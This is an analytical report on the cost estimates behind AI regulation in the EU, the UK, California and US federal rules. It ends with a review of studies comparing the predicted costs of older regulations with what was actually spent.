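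| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | No new ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | None given |

The Commission had several policy options for the dates. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted fixed dates, while two telecoms groups wanted a full year after the standards were ready. The Commission could also have considered keeping the original date and compared the result with both proposals. Ending a duty on more than 200,000 companies is not a technical change, although some of the other amendments are, such as the codes for classifying inspection bodies.

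*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the Parliament's research service, notes that the Commission's own guidance calls for an impact assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact and whenever the Commission can choose between alternatives. Under the 2016 agreement, proposals in the Commission's work programme should generally come with an assessment, and the 2025 programme had announced a digital omnibus. In September 2025, the Parliament had asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

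The Commission's call for evidence on its digital proposals closed on 14 October 2025 with 513 responses, and 106 small firms answered a separate questionnaire. But the Commission published the proposal five weeks after the call closed, and wrote that, apart from the consultations, it had relied mainly on its own internal analysis.

### Where the savings come from

In the staff document, SWD(2025) 836, the European Commission estimates total savings of €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. It also says that no reliable calculations of compliance costs exist, because most of the Act does not yet apply. Officials therefore combined the 2021 estimates with Eurostat figures and a survey of companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. The survey ran for two weeks in September 2025 and got 44 responses.

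AI literacy accounts for more than half of even the higher total. Eurostat counts 1.65 million EU firms with at least ten employees, of which 13.5%, or 222,750, use AI. Officials multiplied that number by €1,000 per firm.

The €1,000 figure is a guess. In the survey, 36% of respondents put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year, 17% at €10,000 to €50,000, and 8% at more than €100,000. Officials reduced these estimates sharply because nearly half the respondents had more than 750 employees and because firms train their staff anyway. Both reasons make sense, but they don't explain why the figure should be €1,000 rather than €300 or €3,000. The calculation also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, although the duty applied to firms of any size.

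The number of firms is nearly as uncertain. If the EU meets its target of three-quarters of companies using AI in 2030, the same formula gives a saving of €1.24 billion. The saving depends heavily on how fast AI spreads, but the headline total is based on AI use staying at the latest survey figure.

The estimated savings from the later dates are €68–204 million. The calculation adds €100 million for verification to the 2021 range of €100–500 million for compliance, for a total of €200–600 million. Officials assumed that costs would be 34% higher without standards, so the savings are 34% of that total.

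The 34% comes from a survey question. Of the respondents, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50%, and 40% gave no figure. Officials didn't explain how they calculated the average, but it is exactly 34% if one uses the midpoints of the two lower bands, counts "more than 80%" as 80%, and treats everyone who gave no figure as expecting no increase. Leaving those respondents out raises the average to 57% and the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The percentages suggest that only 15 or 30 companies answered the question, so neither average is very reliable.

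It is also odd to call this saving annual, because it lasts only until companies can use the standards.

The savings estimate for firms slightly above the small-business limit appears to contain an error. Officials started with 38,000 firms and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers are affected. That gives about 520 firms, but the document gives 1,250, which is close to the result without the 41%. The saving should have been about €1 million instead of €2.5 million. This hardly changes the total, but an outside reviewer would probably have caught it.

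The only other sizeable saving comes from replacing at least 117 national supervisors with 55 people at EU level. Officials expected the AI Office to oversee at least 230 AI systems and up to 100 more inside large platforms, but warned that the number could be much higher as AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, become more sophisticated. They did not test how a higher number would affect the €3.7 million saving.

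Three of these calculations use the 2021 assumption that 5% to 15% of AI systems are high-risk, although by then officials could have checked it against Liebl and Klein's sample.

The claimed savings were also estimated for a version of the law that did not pass. Niestadt reported savings of up to €429.5 million for businesses while the Parliament was still working on its position. The final law keeps a weaker literacy duty and a shorter registration form. If neither change saves anything, the total falls to between €74 million and €210 million. The true figure is presumably higher, since a duty to support training is easier to meet than one to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

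### The €40,400 system

Compliance costs look much higher in another estimate than they did in 2021. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the Commission estimated €23,850 to €40,400 per system. Mills describes this as the incremental cost for high-risk systems already subject to product-safety and quality-management rules, but does not name the document it comes from.

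The figure does not appear in the AI chapter of the staff document. That chapter repeats the 2021 figures of about €10,000 per system plus verification. Without a primary document, nobody can tell which duties the higher figure includes, and the answer matters a great deal:

| 2021 figure | What it covers | The new range compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| €6,859 | Data, documentation and user information, after deducting work firms do anyway | 3.5 to 5.9 times as high |
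| €10,780 | The same, with nothing deducted | 2.2 to 3.7 times as high |
| €29,277 | All five requirements, with nothing deducted | From 19% lower to 38% higher |

Until its source is found, the new figure isn't evidence that the 2021 estimate was too low. Comparing €40,400 with €10,000 could suggest that costs have quadrupled, but if the new range covers all five requirements, the contractors' 2021 figure falls within it and there may be no increase. The word "incremental" suggests that someone deducted existing work, which would make the first row the better match, but the deduction might cover only quality management.

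DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, puts the cost of complying with the AI Act much higher, at about €3.3 billion a year, according to Digital Watch's *DIGITALEUROPE urges changes to EU AI Act rules for industry*. That is at least five times the Commission's range including verification costs. It is close to what the Commission expected in 2021 if the requirements had applied to all AI, but the similarity could be a coincidence, and we can't tell without knowing how DIGITALEUROPE calculated its figure.

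### What the delay costs

The Commission counted the savings from applying the rules later but did not put a monetary value on the benefits that people would lose. Its proposal says the omnibus should not change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the Act would still cover the same systems and impose the same requirements. Officials are more candid in the staff document, where they accept that the delay could postpone the Act's protection of those rights. They call this proportionate because applying the rules on time might be impossible or extremely costly.

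The 2021 assessment had put no value on that protection, so the sixteen-month delay had a price on one side only.

The Commission's own figures show how large the benefits would have to be for the delay to be a mistake. If the yearly cost of compliance and verification is C and the yearly benefit is B, applying the rules on time without standards would give a net benefit of B − 1.34C a year, while postponing them gives zero. Delay is therefore better only if B is less than 1.34C, which is €268–804 million a year with C at €200–600 million.

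This treats all the costs as yearly. If firms pay them once for each system, the delay only postpones much of the cost, which weakens the case for delay.

On the other hand, rules with no authority to enforce them would have prevented less harm in their first year, so B is smaller during the delay than once enforcement is working. This is the best argument for the Commission's choice, and an assessment could have examined it country by country.

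A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so some systems will never have to comply. Those meant for public authorities must do so by August 2030 regardless. But a private employer could buy a CV sorter in the autumn of 2027 and keep using it for years outside the high-risk rules. The delay adds sixteen months of sales to this exempt group. How much that matters depends on how often companies redesign their products. If AI keeps improving quickly, many will replace the underlying model within a year or two, but it will not always be obvious whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. The staff document describes the effect of the later dates on society as a possible slight delay and doesn't discuss the exempt systems.

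### Critics and defenders

Niestadt reports that BEUC, which represents consumer groups, argued that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. It objected to the later dates, the end of the literacy duty and the loss of registration. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed the same changes to literacy and registration. Shortly before the Commission published the proposal, civil society groups including EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, demanded that it stop any attempt to reopen the Act.

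The estimated savings from ending registration had little to do with what people cared about. Registration matters to critics because companies decide for themselves whether a system in a listed high-risk category is harmless enough to escape the high-risk rules, and outsiders can find those decisions in the register. The Commission wanted to abolish the entries to save €148,500 a year across the EU, or €100 per affected company. Even a tiny benefit from registration would exceed that saving, and the Parliament and the Council kept the register.

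Defenders of the omnibus answer that, without changes to the Act, companies would have faced a deadline they could not sensibly meet. More than three-quarters of the AI developers in one Commission consultation named the missing standards and guidance as their main difficulty. Firms would have had to pay lawyers to guess what the standards would require, and then perhaps redo the work. Critics mostly did not address this argument, though some consumer groups and standards bodies replied that delay would discourage companies from preparing.

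Industry also wanted AI in regulated products to come under the laws for those products. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) replied to objections to this idea, including that it would create a legal vacuum and that it was deregulation presented as simplification. Manufacturers' main argument is that machines and medical devices already have to pass safety checks, which lawmakers could extend to AI. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025) provides independent support for part of this, reporting that companies struggle most with the overlap between EU laws and that the AI Act itself is not the main obstacle.

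The final law grants the request for machinery only, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. This may save companies more than several of the items in the Commission's total, but the staff document contains no estimate of it because lawmakers added it during the negotiations. They also added the new ban on sexual images then, so the document has no estimate for that either. The ban is the only major change that the European Union attributes to developments in technology and society since the Act passed.

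### Urgency and the revised rules

In November 2025 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three other proposals, on companies' duties to check their supply chains, farm policy and migrant smuggling. The Commission had treated them as urgent and skipped steps that its own rules normally require, without justifying this well enough. The Ombudsman accepted that urgent cases may need a faster procedure, but wanted the Commission to apply its rules predictably and to explain and record any exception.

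The finding did not concern the AI omnibus. The Commission also gave a different reason for skipping the AI assessment, saying that the changes were technical rather than that it had no time.

In April 2026 the Commission revised its rules to provide the lighter assessment for targeted changes and the waiver for the most urgent cases. The AI omnibus was proposed before this revision, in November 2025, and had no impact assessment for the Regulatory Scrutiny Board to review. The Commission called the omnibus amendments "targeted" throughout, so a similar proposal today would probably get the lighter assessment and a recommendation from the board, which would be an improvement. But the Commission could also have argued that the omnibus was urgent, because the high-risk rules were due to apply nine months later. Under the revised rules, a commissioner who accepted that argument could waive the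 assessment altogether.

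## Assessments of AI rules in the United Kingdom and the United States

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper (a policy proposal) on AI regulation, together with the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023). Officials took most of their compliance cost estimates from the study that Renda and colleagues had written for the European Commission, and reduced them by percentages for which they had no evidence.

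### The British options

Officials compared doing nothing with three policies. Under option 1, existing regulators would voluntarily apply a common set of principles, such as fairness and transparency. Option 2, which the government preferred, would add a legal duty on regulators to consider the principles and a central team to coordinate them. Option 3 would create a new AI regulator to enforce rules copied from the EU's draft of April 2021.

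The figures below are in £ million over ten years, in 2019 prices, with a discount rate of 3.5%.

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators' costs | 45.0 | 131.6 | 385.3 |
| Reading the new rules | 2.7 | 5.2 | 33.7 |
| Compliance | 107.4 | 201.9 | 6,664.0 |
| Profits lost to bans | 48.4 | 48.4 | 483.7 |
| Priced benefits | 35.9 | 35.9 | 56.7 |
| Net present value | −167.6 | −351.1 | −7,510.1 |

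Doing nothing has a net present value of zero by definition, so the preferred option ranked third out of four on that measure. The yearly business cost of £29.7 million is the direct cost to business spread evenly over the ten years. It excludes regulators' spending, which is a third of the total.

The EU study's cost estimates, adjusted for British wages, were £36,981 per high-risk system and £3,305 per other system that interacts with people. For option 2, officials assumed that a business would bear 10% of those costs. They also assumed that 80% of companies selling AI and 10% of companies using it would take some action, and that the companies using AI would pay half as much as those selling it. In their table of assumptions, they rated each of these percentages red, with the comment "No evidence to support this estimate".

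These percentages account for most of the gap between options 2 and 3. For companies that use AI, option 2 costs 10% × 10% × 50%, or 0.5%, of what full EU compliance by everyone would cost. Option 3 costs 40% × 50%, or 20%, which is 40 times as much regardless of the number of companies or the compliance cost per system.

Officials tested several inputs but not the 10% share of EU costs. Doubling that share would lower option 2's net present value from −£351.1 million to −£553 million. Even at 100%, the value would be about −£2.2 billion, still far better than option 3. The ranking of the two options is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of −£351.1 million.

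The staffing estimate is also surprisingly low. Officials assumed that 61 regulators with 300 staff each would grow by 0.3%, which is 55 extra people in total, or slightly less than one per regulator. *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), the study the government had commissioned from Frontier Economics, assumed 500 staff each and growth of 1.5%, which is 458 extra people, though for a stricter policy with some binding requirements.

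### Projecting firms and AI use

The forecast of AI use started from 2020, when about 432,000 British companies, or 15%, used at least one AI technology. Officials expected 573,000 by 2023. They estimated that 3,269 companies sold AI in 2022 and 3,388 in 2023. They based estimates for later years on a forecast of AI revenue, attributing 28% of its growth to new firms and 72% to existing firms having more systems.

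At the 2023 growth rate of 3.6%, the number of AI sellers would take about 19 years to double. But Frontier Economics started from only 1,506 AI firms in 2020, less than half the official figure for 2022. Most of that difference probably comes from how the two sources defined an AI firm. Even with an accurate growth rate, an analyst could still be off by a factor of two because of the definition.

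Officials also assumed that a small company using AI had one AI system in 2020, a medium-sized company two and a large company three. This was a reasonable way to count when companies bought a separate product for each task, but it works badly when a company's staff use one chatbot to screen applicants, answer customers and check invoices, because the regulator could count that as one system or three. The survey behind the officials' forecast was also older than the EU's draft, which they criticised for predating ChatGPT.

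### Bans, trust and the unpriced benefits

To estimate how many firms a central regulator would ban, government staff rated each sector's AI risk as low, medium or high and assumed a ban rate for each level, such as 5% of AI firms in a medium-risk sector. Weighting the sectors by their number of firms gave an average of 3.2%. For regulation by existing bodies, Frontier Economics halved this to 1.6%, because interviewees expected specialists to identify dangerous systems more precisely. Officials used a tenth of the central regulator's figure for options 1 and 2.

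For option 3, this meant banning 110 firms with average revenue of £3.4 million. That seems high for a law that bans only a few practices. In a classification of 106 business systems published later in 2023, Liebl and Klein found one that the EU might ban. Officials had a survey in which 2.8% of AI companies thought they might fall into the banned category, but those companies were interpreting an unfinished draft.

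Bans were the largest source of lost revenue in Frontier Economics' model, which counts every lost sale as a cost but leaves out the value of preventing harm. The model's figures alone would therefore favour having no bans, but Frontier Economics warned readers against this conclusion and told them to consider the unquantified benefits too.

The only benefit given a monetary value was higher demand from consumers as their trust in AI rose. The consultants interviewed seven AI companies, held a workshop with seven others, and spoke to one regulator and two AI experts. Based on these conversations, they assumed that transparency requirements would raise trust by half a point on a five-point scale, and that bans would raise it by a quarter of a point.

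They then averaged the effects of all the measures in a package, when they should arguably have added them up. Averaging means that including a measure with no effect on trust lowers the package's estimated effect. The central-regulator package has six measures, three of which have no effect on trust. Its average is 0.08 points, but it would be 0.16 without those three.

The consultants used a study of how perceived risk affects online shopping to estimate how trust would affect AI sales. Officials assumed that option 2 would raise trust by 0.05 points, which would increase AI sales by 0.24% and profits by £2.7 million in 2023. They assumed the same rise for option 1. The legal duty and the central team cost £184 million more over ten years, but under these assumptions they added nothing to the priced benefits.

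Officials rated the other benefits only as low, medium or high. These included less harm from AI, clearer rules for business, better-informed consumers and higher-quality products. As an example, they estimated the benefit of reducing one harm, workplace discrimination, using an earlier report's estimate that it cost Britain £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that cost and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be roughly £100 million. But the report was no longer online, and officials could not say what period the £127 billion covered. If it was a yearly figure, this one benefit would be worth about £860 million over ten years and option 2 would easily pay for itself. If it was a total for the whole period, option 2 would still have a net cost of about £250 million.

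The government launched the principles without legislation, as planned, and in February 2024 it postponed the legal duty. The Labour government elected that July promised a different law, covering developers of the most powerful models, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. This left Britain with something like option 1 plus part of the central team from option 2, a combination whose costs the assessment had not estimated.

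### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, must produce a full economic assessment when a rule's impact exceeds $50 million. In 2024 it drafted a package that included cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT). A business using ADMT for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, would have to tell people beforehand, let them opt out and explain on request how it uses the technology. The first draft also covered extensive profiling and the use of personal data to train ADMT.

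Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, estimated that the package would cost businesses $3.5 billion in its first year, including $835 million for ADMT. They did not know how many businesses the ADMT rules would cover, so they calculated costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the privacy law. They assumed each covered business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days. At $91.14 an hour, that is $21,874 to $32,810 per business.

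Multiplying the average of the three scenarios, 30,524 businesses, by the midpoint of the cost range, $27,342, gives $835 million. The lowest combination gives $286 million and the highest gives $1.7 billion. The economists estimated the hours from their own understanding of the rules and from what industry experts had told them about the other parts of the package.

The hourly rate covers only wages. British officials added 22% for pensions, taxes and overheads, and doing the same in California would raise the first-year cost to about $1 billion.

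Behnke and colleagues assumed that costs in later years would be 15% to 30% of the first year's and would fall over time. They thought the use of ADMT would probably grow rapidly but saw no way to estimate by how much. They expected companies to incur some of the cost anyway, because other jurisdictions' laws would require similar work. Their main example was Colorado's AI law, which the state legislature later postponed.

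The package's monetized benefits, which averaged $18.6 billion a year, came from preventing cybercrime. None came from the ADMT rules, so if assessed alone, those rules would have appeared to bring only costs, as the British policy nearly did.

Even the estimate that the package would prevent $18.6 billion a year in cybercrime losses needs some explaining. The FBI recorded just under $2.2 billion of reported losses in California in 2023. Total losses would have to be far higher than that for the package to prevent $18.6 billion a year, whether because most victims never report the crime, because crime grows quickly, or both.

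### Objections and a narrower rule

The California Department of Finance (2024) broadly accepted the method but questioned the economic modeling that used its results. The economists had described a $6 billion rise in state tax revenue as 0.3% of the total, which implied annual revenue of about $2 trillion. The correct share was 2% to 3%. The model also projected that statewide investment would fall by 5.5% in 2027, which the economists called small, and then rise by nearly 36% by 2036. The department asked them to justify this.

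Business groups objected to the rule itself as well as its cost. CalChamber (2025), whose members provide about a quarter of the state's private-sector jobs, argued that the agency was exceeding its legal powers. The Center for Data Innovation (2025) pointed to the broad definition of ADMT.

The agency then narrowed the rules. According to Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment*, it dropped behavioural advertising as a trigger for the ADMT duties, limited them to significant decisions and phased in the audits by company revenue. IAPP's *CPPA board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the projected cost of the whole package fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion over ten years. The total does not show how much of the fall came from the ADMT rules. In a letter published by the California Privacy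 Protection Agency, estate agents complained that even the modified text could cost each business tens of thousands of dollars.

At the same time, the estimated benefits over ten years rose from about $186 billion, as implied by the first assessment, to a final figure of $282 billion, still mostly from less crime. A narrower rule should not prevent more crime, so the increase, which is several times the cost of the entire package, presumably came from the updated model.

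The package took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *CCPA Regulations Issue Brief* (2025), but the National Law Review gives the compliance date for the ADMT rules as 1 January 2027, when the assessment will be more than two years old.

### Asking language models for the hours

Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, tried another way of estimating compliance time. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at a regulated company and estimate the hours needed. These are the results for California's ADMT rules:

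| Source | First-year hours |
|---|---|
| Official assessment | 240–360 |
| ChatGPT | 80–300 |
| Claude | 450–640 |
| Grok | 480–730 |

Rinehart concluded that the official estimates were probably too low. The results for later years support this conclusion, since all three chatbots gave higher figures than the official 36 to 108 hours. The first-year results support it less well, because ChatGPT's range is lower than the official one at both ends.

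Nobody can tell which chatbot's estimates are right. Rinehart took the idea from a study that used language models to simulate 1,052 real people and compared the simulations with those people. The simulated compliance officers did not work for real companies, so there was nothing to compare their answers with. Rinehart called all of the estimates "heroic" and presented them as a gut check, which seems fair. A chatbot's list of tasks could help an official spot work the assessment had missed, even if its estimates of the hours are no better than a guess.

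The dollar totals in Rinehart's article should not be used because they seem to be ten times too high. Rinehart puts the ten-year cost of the ADMT rules at $18 billion to $28 billion, using the official inputs and a 2% discount rate, but those inputs give about $1.9 billion to $2.9 billion. The official estimate for the entire package was only about $10 billion.

Rinehart's objection to the wage rate is stronger. Small companies often hire contractors, and the article cites a market rate of $395 an hour for some web developers, more than four times the official wage. Applying that rate to every business would overstate the cost, but some businesses will certainly pay it.

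### What escapes analysis in Washington

A 1993 executive order requires US federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, and to do a full analysis of any rule that would affect the economy by at least $100 million a year (the threshold was $200 million from 2023 until January 2025). Independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission were exempt from the order's review process until President Trump brought them under it in February 2025.

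The requirement applies to general rules that agencies make. It does not cover acts of Congress, state laws, executive orders, voluntary agreements with companies or action against a single firm. California's requirement covers agencies but not the legislature, so nobody would have had to estimate the cost of the ADMT duties if the legislature had written them into a statute.

Rules for a handful of AI developers can also fall below the threshold. In 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies with the most advanced models or very large computing clusters report to it every quarter. It estimated that this would take 5,000 hours of work a year in total for up to 15 companies but, as Rinehart notes, gave no dollar figure. At California's wage for developers, those hours would cost the whole industry about $456,000 a year. Trade groups said the estimate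 of hours was far too low, and the head of a payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Even at the highest figure, the total for 15 companies would be about $12 million a year.

Benefits count towards the threshold too. A reporting rule that prevented an average of $100 million of harm a year would need a full analysis, but the agency would have to estimate the harm to know that the rule met the threshold.

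Congress has exempted export controls from the usual duty to publish a draft and invite comments, but the 1993 order still covers exports of non-defence goods. The January 2025 rule on AI chips, which would have required licences for exports to much of the world, was therefore not exempt from cost-benefit review simply because it concerned national security. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department estimated the rule's costs and benefits in monetary terms. The department announced in May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it.

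The arrangements of 2026 are even harder to appraise. In June an executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks, and OpenAI limited a release at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

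A licensing rule would normally need an analysis of the costs of delayed releases and the harm the checks prevent, but a voluntary framework does not. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot check any analysis officials may have done of its costs and benefits.

### Could cost-benefit review stop a frontier AI rule?

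Some supporters of AI regulation worry about the opposite problem, that a federal rule on the most advanced models would be analyzed and fail. Slower innovation is fairly easy to describe as a cost, while the benefit may be a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. A researcher who studied this in 2024 began with that worry but came to doubt it after examining each stage at which a rule could fail.

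Agencies often write the analysis after they have settled on the rule, so it seldom changes their minds. At OIRA, the White House office that reviews draft rules, a president's political priorities usually outweigh economists' objections. Many analyses are also too superficial to tell reviewers how strict a rule should be. One researcher guessed that fewer than 15% were good enough to do this, though perhaps more for AI rules. Narrow technical rules are the exception, because OIRA can more easily compare the costs of different limits.

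Companies challenge most large rules in court, and about 30% of the challenged rules fail. But judges mostly look at procedure and legal authority. When they do examine the economics, the agency generally needs to give a reason for each choice, even a controversial one. Cass Sunstein, a former head of OIRA, has suggested that a rule costing $600 million could survive even if the agency put no dollar value on its benefits, provided the rule was meant to prevent a financial crisis. The same reasoning could apply to a rule meant to prevent AI disasters.

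The researcher acknowledged that the findings were uncertain. Much of the work rested on a few conversations with experts, and the Supreme Court overturned a major doctrine of deference to agencies shortly before the findings were published. The researcher also warned that a new Trump administration might bring back caps on regulatory costs.

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal for each new one, and to bring the total cost of new rules below zero for that fiscal year. Such a cap can block a rule because of its costs, however large its benefits. The order exempts rules with a national security function, so the adoption of a frontier AI rule could depend more on whether officials classify it that way than on its cost-benefit analysis.

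### Which way the estimates were wrong

The British and Californian inputs aged in different directions:

| Input | Assumption | What changed | Effect on the original cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: legal duty on regulators | Starts in 2023 | The government held it back | Too high |
| Britain: AI systems per user company | One to three in 2020 | General-purpose models made new uses cheap | Probably too low |
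| California: uses covered | Decisions, profiling and training | The agency narrowed the rule | Too high |
| California: growth in ADMT use | Not estimated | AI spread to more tasks | Later years probably too low |
| California: developer time | 240–360 hours | AI now writes much routine code | Possibly too high |

Two of the five changes were government decisions that had little to do with AI capabilities. In the EU, too, late standards disrupted the timetable more than new models did. Even with a perfect forecast of AI progress, an official would still have estimated the costs of a British duty that never took effect and Californian duties that the agency later dropped.

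California's estimates of $10 billion and $4.8 billion are for different rules, so the lower figure does not show that the first estimate was too high for the first draft. Rinehart's chatbot results and companies' comments on the federal reporting proposal mostly suggested that the official estimates were too low, but the companies had an interest in saying so and the chatbots had no data.

The errors in net benefits also run in both directions. Leaving most benefits without a monetary value made the British policy look worse than it was, and would have done the same to the ADMT rules if anyone had assessed them separately. In the Californian package, a very large and uncertain saving from reduced cybercrime made all the rules look worthwhile. It will be some time before actual spending can be used to check the estimates, because no Californian business has to comply with the ADMT rules until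 January 2027.

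## Studies comparing predicted and actual costs

Most of the AI rules discussed so far do not apply yet, so nobody can compare what officials predicted with what companies spent. Researchers have made that comparison for several dozen older rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety. The predicted costs were often badly wrong, even though the technology was changing much more slowly than AI is now.

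### What the comparisons found

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates*, found that agencies had overestimated total costs for 14 of 28 rules and underestimated them for only three. Their earlier working paper (1999), which covers 25 rules, explains the method. They consulted more than 50 experts and kept the rules that had both an agency estimate and a fairly detailed later study. They scored agencies' estimates of the pollution or risk removed, the cost per unit removed, and the total cost, counting an estimate as accurate if the actual figure fell within the agency's range or within 25% of its single figure.

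The White House budget office (OMB 2005) applied the same 25% test to the benefits as well as the costs of 47 federal rules issued between 1975 and 1996.

| | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 1999: amount removed | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| OMB, 2005: benefits | 19 | 18 | 2 | 8 |
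| Costs | 16 | 12 | 12 | 7 |
| Benefits relative to costs | 22 | 11 | 14 | 0 |

Harrington and colleagues found that the two main agencies in their sample, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), underestimated the cost of cleaning up each plant or each tonne about as often as they overestimated it. People who say that regulators overestimate costs usually mean this unit cost. Total costs came in below the estimates largely because the rules removed less pollution or risk than the agencies had expected, so the public also received less benefit.

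OMB found only slightly more overestimates of costs than underestimates, and the difference comes entirely from one study of six appliance efficiency standards. Without those standards, 12 cost estimates were too high and 12 too low. The errors in benefit estimates were much more lopsided. Of the 18 accurate benefit estimates, 12 were for pesticide bans, which by definition remove as much of the pesticide as officials predicted.

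As OMB noted, the shortfall in benefits fits the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own plans. Benefits would also fall short if agencies were honest and some companies ignored the rules.

Reviewers can also score the same evidence differently. Both reviews used a 1988 study of OSHA's rule on coke ovens, which found that companies had spent far less than expected because many hadn't fully complied. Harrington and colleagues counted this as an overestimate of total costs. OMB concluded that companies hadn't complied because the required equipment wasn't feasible, so OSHA must have underestimated the equipment's true cost. *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation* (2006) calls a $1 trillion estimate of the total cost of US regulation "deeply problematic" and OMB's comparison only slightly less so.

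Later studies draw more cautious conclusions about the direction of the errors. Morgenstern (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, made 34 comparisons across nine case studies and found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules. They could judge the total cost of only three rules, and found that the EPA had probably overestimated two and was about right on the third. The EPA's estimates of cost per unit were probably too high for four rules and too low for two. They concluded that the evidence does not show whether EPA estimates are generally too high or too low.

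### Why the estimates were wrong

Innovation is the most common explanation for why actual costs fall below predictions. When US officials prepared to phase out CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, nobody could commercially produce the compound that most new American car air conditioners would use from 1991. The EPA expected most car factories to meet a rule on paint fumes by installing expensive equipment to capture the fumes, but manufacturers mostly changed the paint. Some innovations are very simple. Officials once estimated that a limit on a chemical in beef would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but after farmers adjusted, they had to destroy only three.

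Agencies tend to miss such changes because they often have to show that companies can comply using existing technology. Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022) concludes from the EPA's later review of its mercury rule that rules should let companies choose how to comply, which generally costs less and works better when something unexpected happens.

But an agency that counts on innovation can underestimate costs. The EPA assumed that large amounts of cheap fuel made from grasses and farm waste would be available to meet a 2010 rule on renewable fuels. They weren't, and compliance probably cost more than the EPA predicted.

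A rule looks cheaper than it is when companies only partly comply with it. OSHA had expected companies to meet its limit on workplace lead by re-engineering their plants, but they mostly gave workers protective gear instead. The gear gave workers some protection, but the air in the plants still had high levels of lead several years later.

Agencies also misjudge the baseline, including how much there is to regulate. OSHA greatly overestimated how many workers its cotton dust rule would affect. Analysts of the 1990 limits on sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, did not foresee that railway deregulation and other changes would have cut emissions by about two million tons even without the limits. Fraas and colleagues found baseline problems for eight of the 13 rules they studied, more than any other source of error. Inadequate allowance for innovation came second, with six.

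Governments change rules after estimating their costs. Harrington and colleagues cite a study of twelve rules in which agencies made cost-saving changes to every rule during drafting. Agencies make some changes days before publication without involving their economists, so the final estimate may describe a stricter rule than the one companies have to follow. Evidence of how often this happens is mostly anecdotal. Changes can also raise costs, as when later international agreements sped up the phase-out of CFCs, or when EU lawmakers added duties to the AI Act.

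Agencies' overestimates of cost are also more likely to go uncorrected than their underestimates, because companies have a strong incentive to complain when an estimate is too low but little reason to point out that it is too high.

The EPA predicted that the sulphur dioxide rule would cost a total of $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and two later studies estimated the actual costs in 1995 and 1996 at about $700 million to $900 million. The rule is the standard example of an exaggerated cost because early industry estimates went as high as $1,500 per ton, while a permit to emit a ton cost about $150 in the late 1990s. The example is often misused, since the $1,500 was not the government's estimate and a permit price is not a total cost.

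### Few rules are ever checked

OMB called its set of 47 rules a convenience sample. They were fewer than a tenth of the major rules issued in the period, and nobody knows whether they were typical. The sample included no rules from some large departments.

Researchers study the rules for which they can get data. Power plants have to report a lot about their fuel, equipment and emissions, so 11 of the 28 studies that Fraas and colleagues reviewed were about the sulphur dioxide programme. Rules that use permit trading or charges are also heavily overrepresented. They made up eight of the 25 rules in the 1999 sample, and agencies had overestimated the costs of seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues suggest that such rules are easier to study and that economists regard them as their own idea. Since trading lets companies find the cheapest way to comply, a sample with so many of these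 rules probably makes overestimates look more common than they are.

Agencies have little reason to check their own work, because checking costs money and may embarrass them. Several experts whom Harrington and colleagues consulted were sure that detailed evidence existed on a particular rule, but nobody could find it.

### What would have happened anyway

Even with complete data on what companies spent, a researcher has to estimate what they would have spent without the rule. In 2000 OSHA issued a rule to prevent injuries from heavy lifting and repetitive work. OSHA predicted that these injuries would fall from 647,344 a year to 517,344 after ten years. Congress repealed the rule before it took effect, and by 2003 the number had fallen to 435,180 without it.

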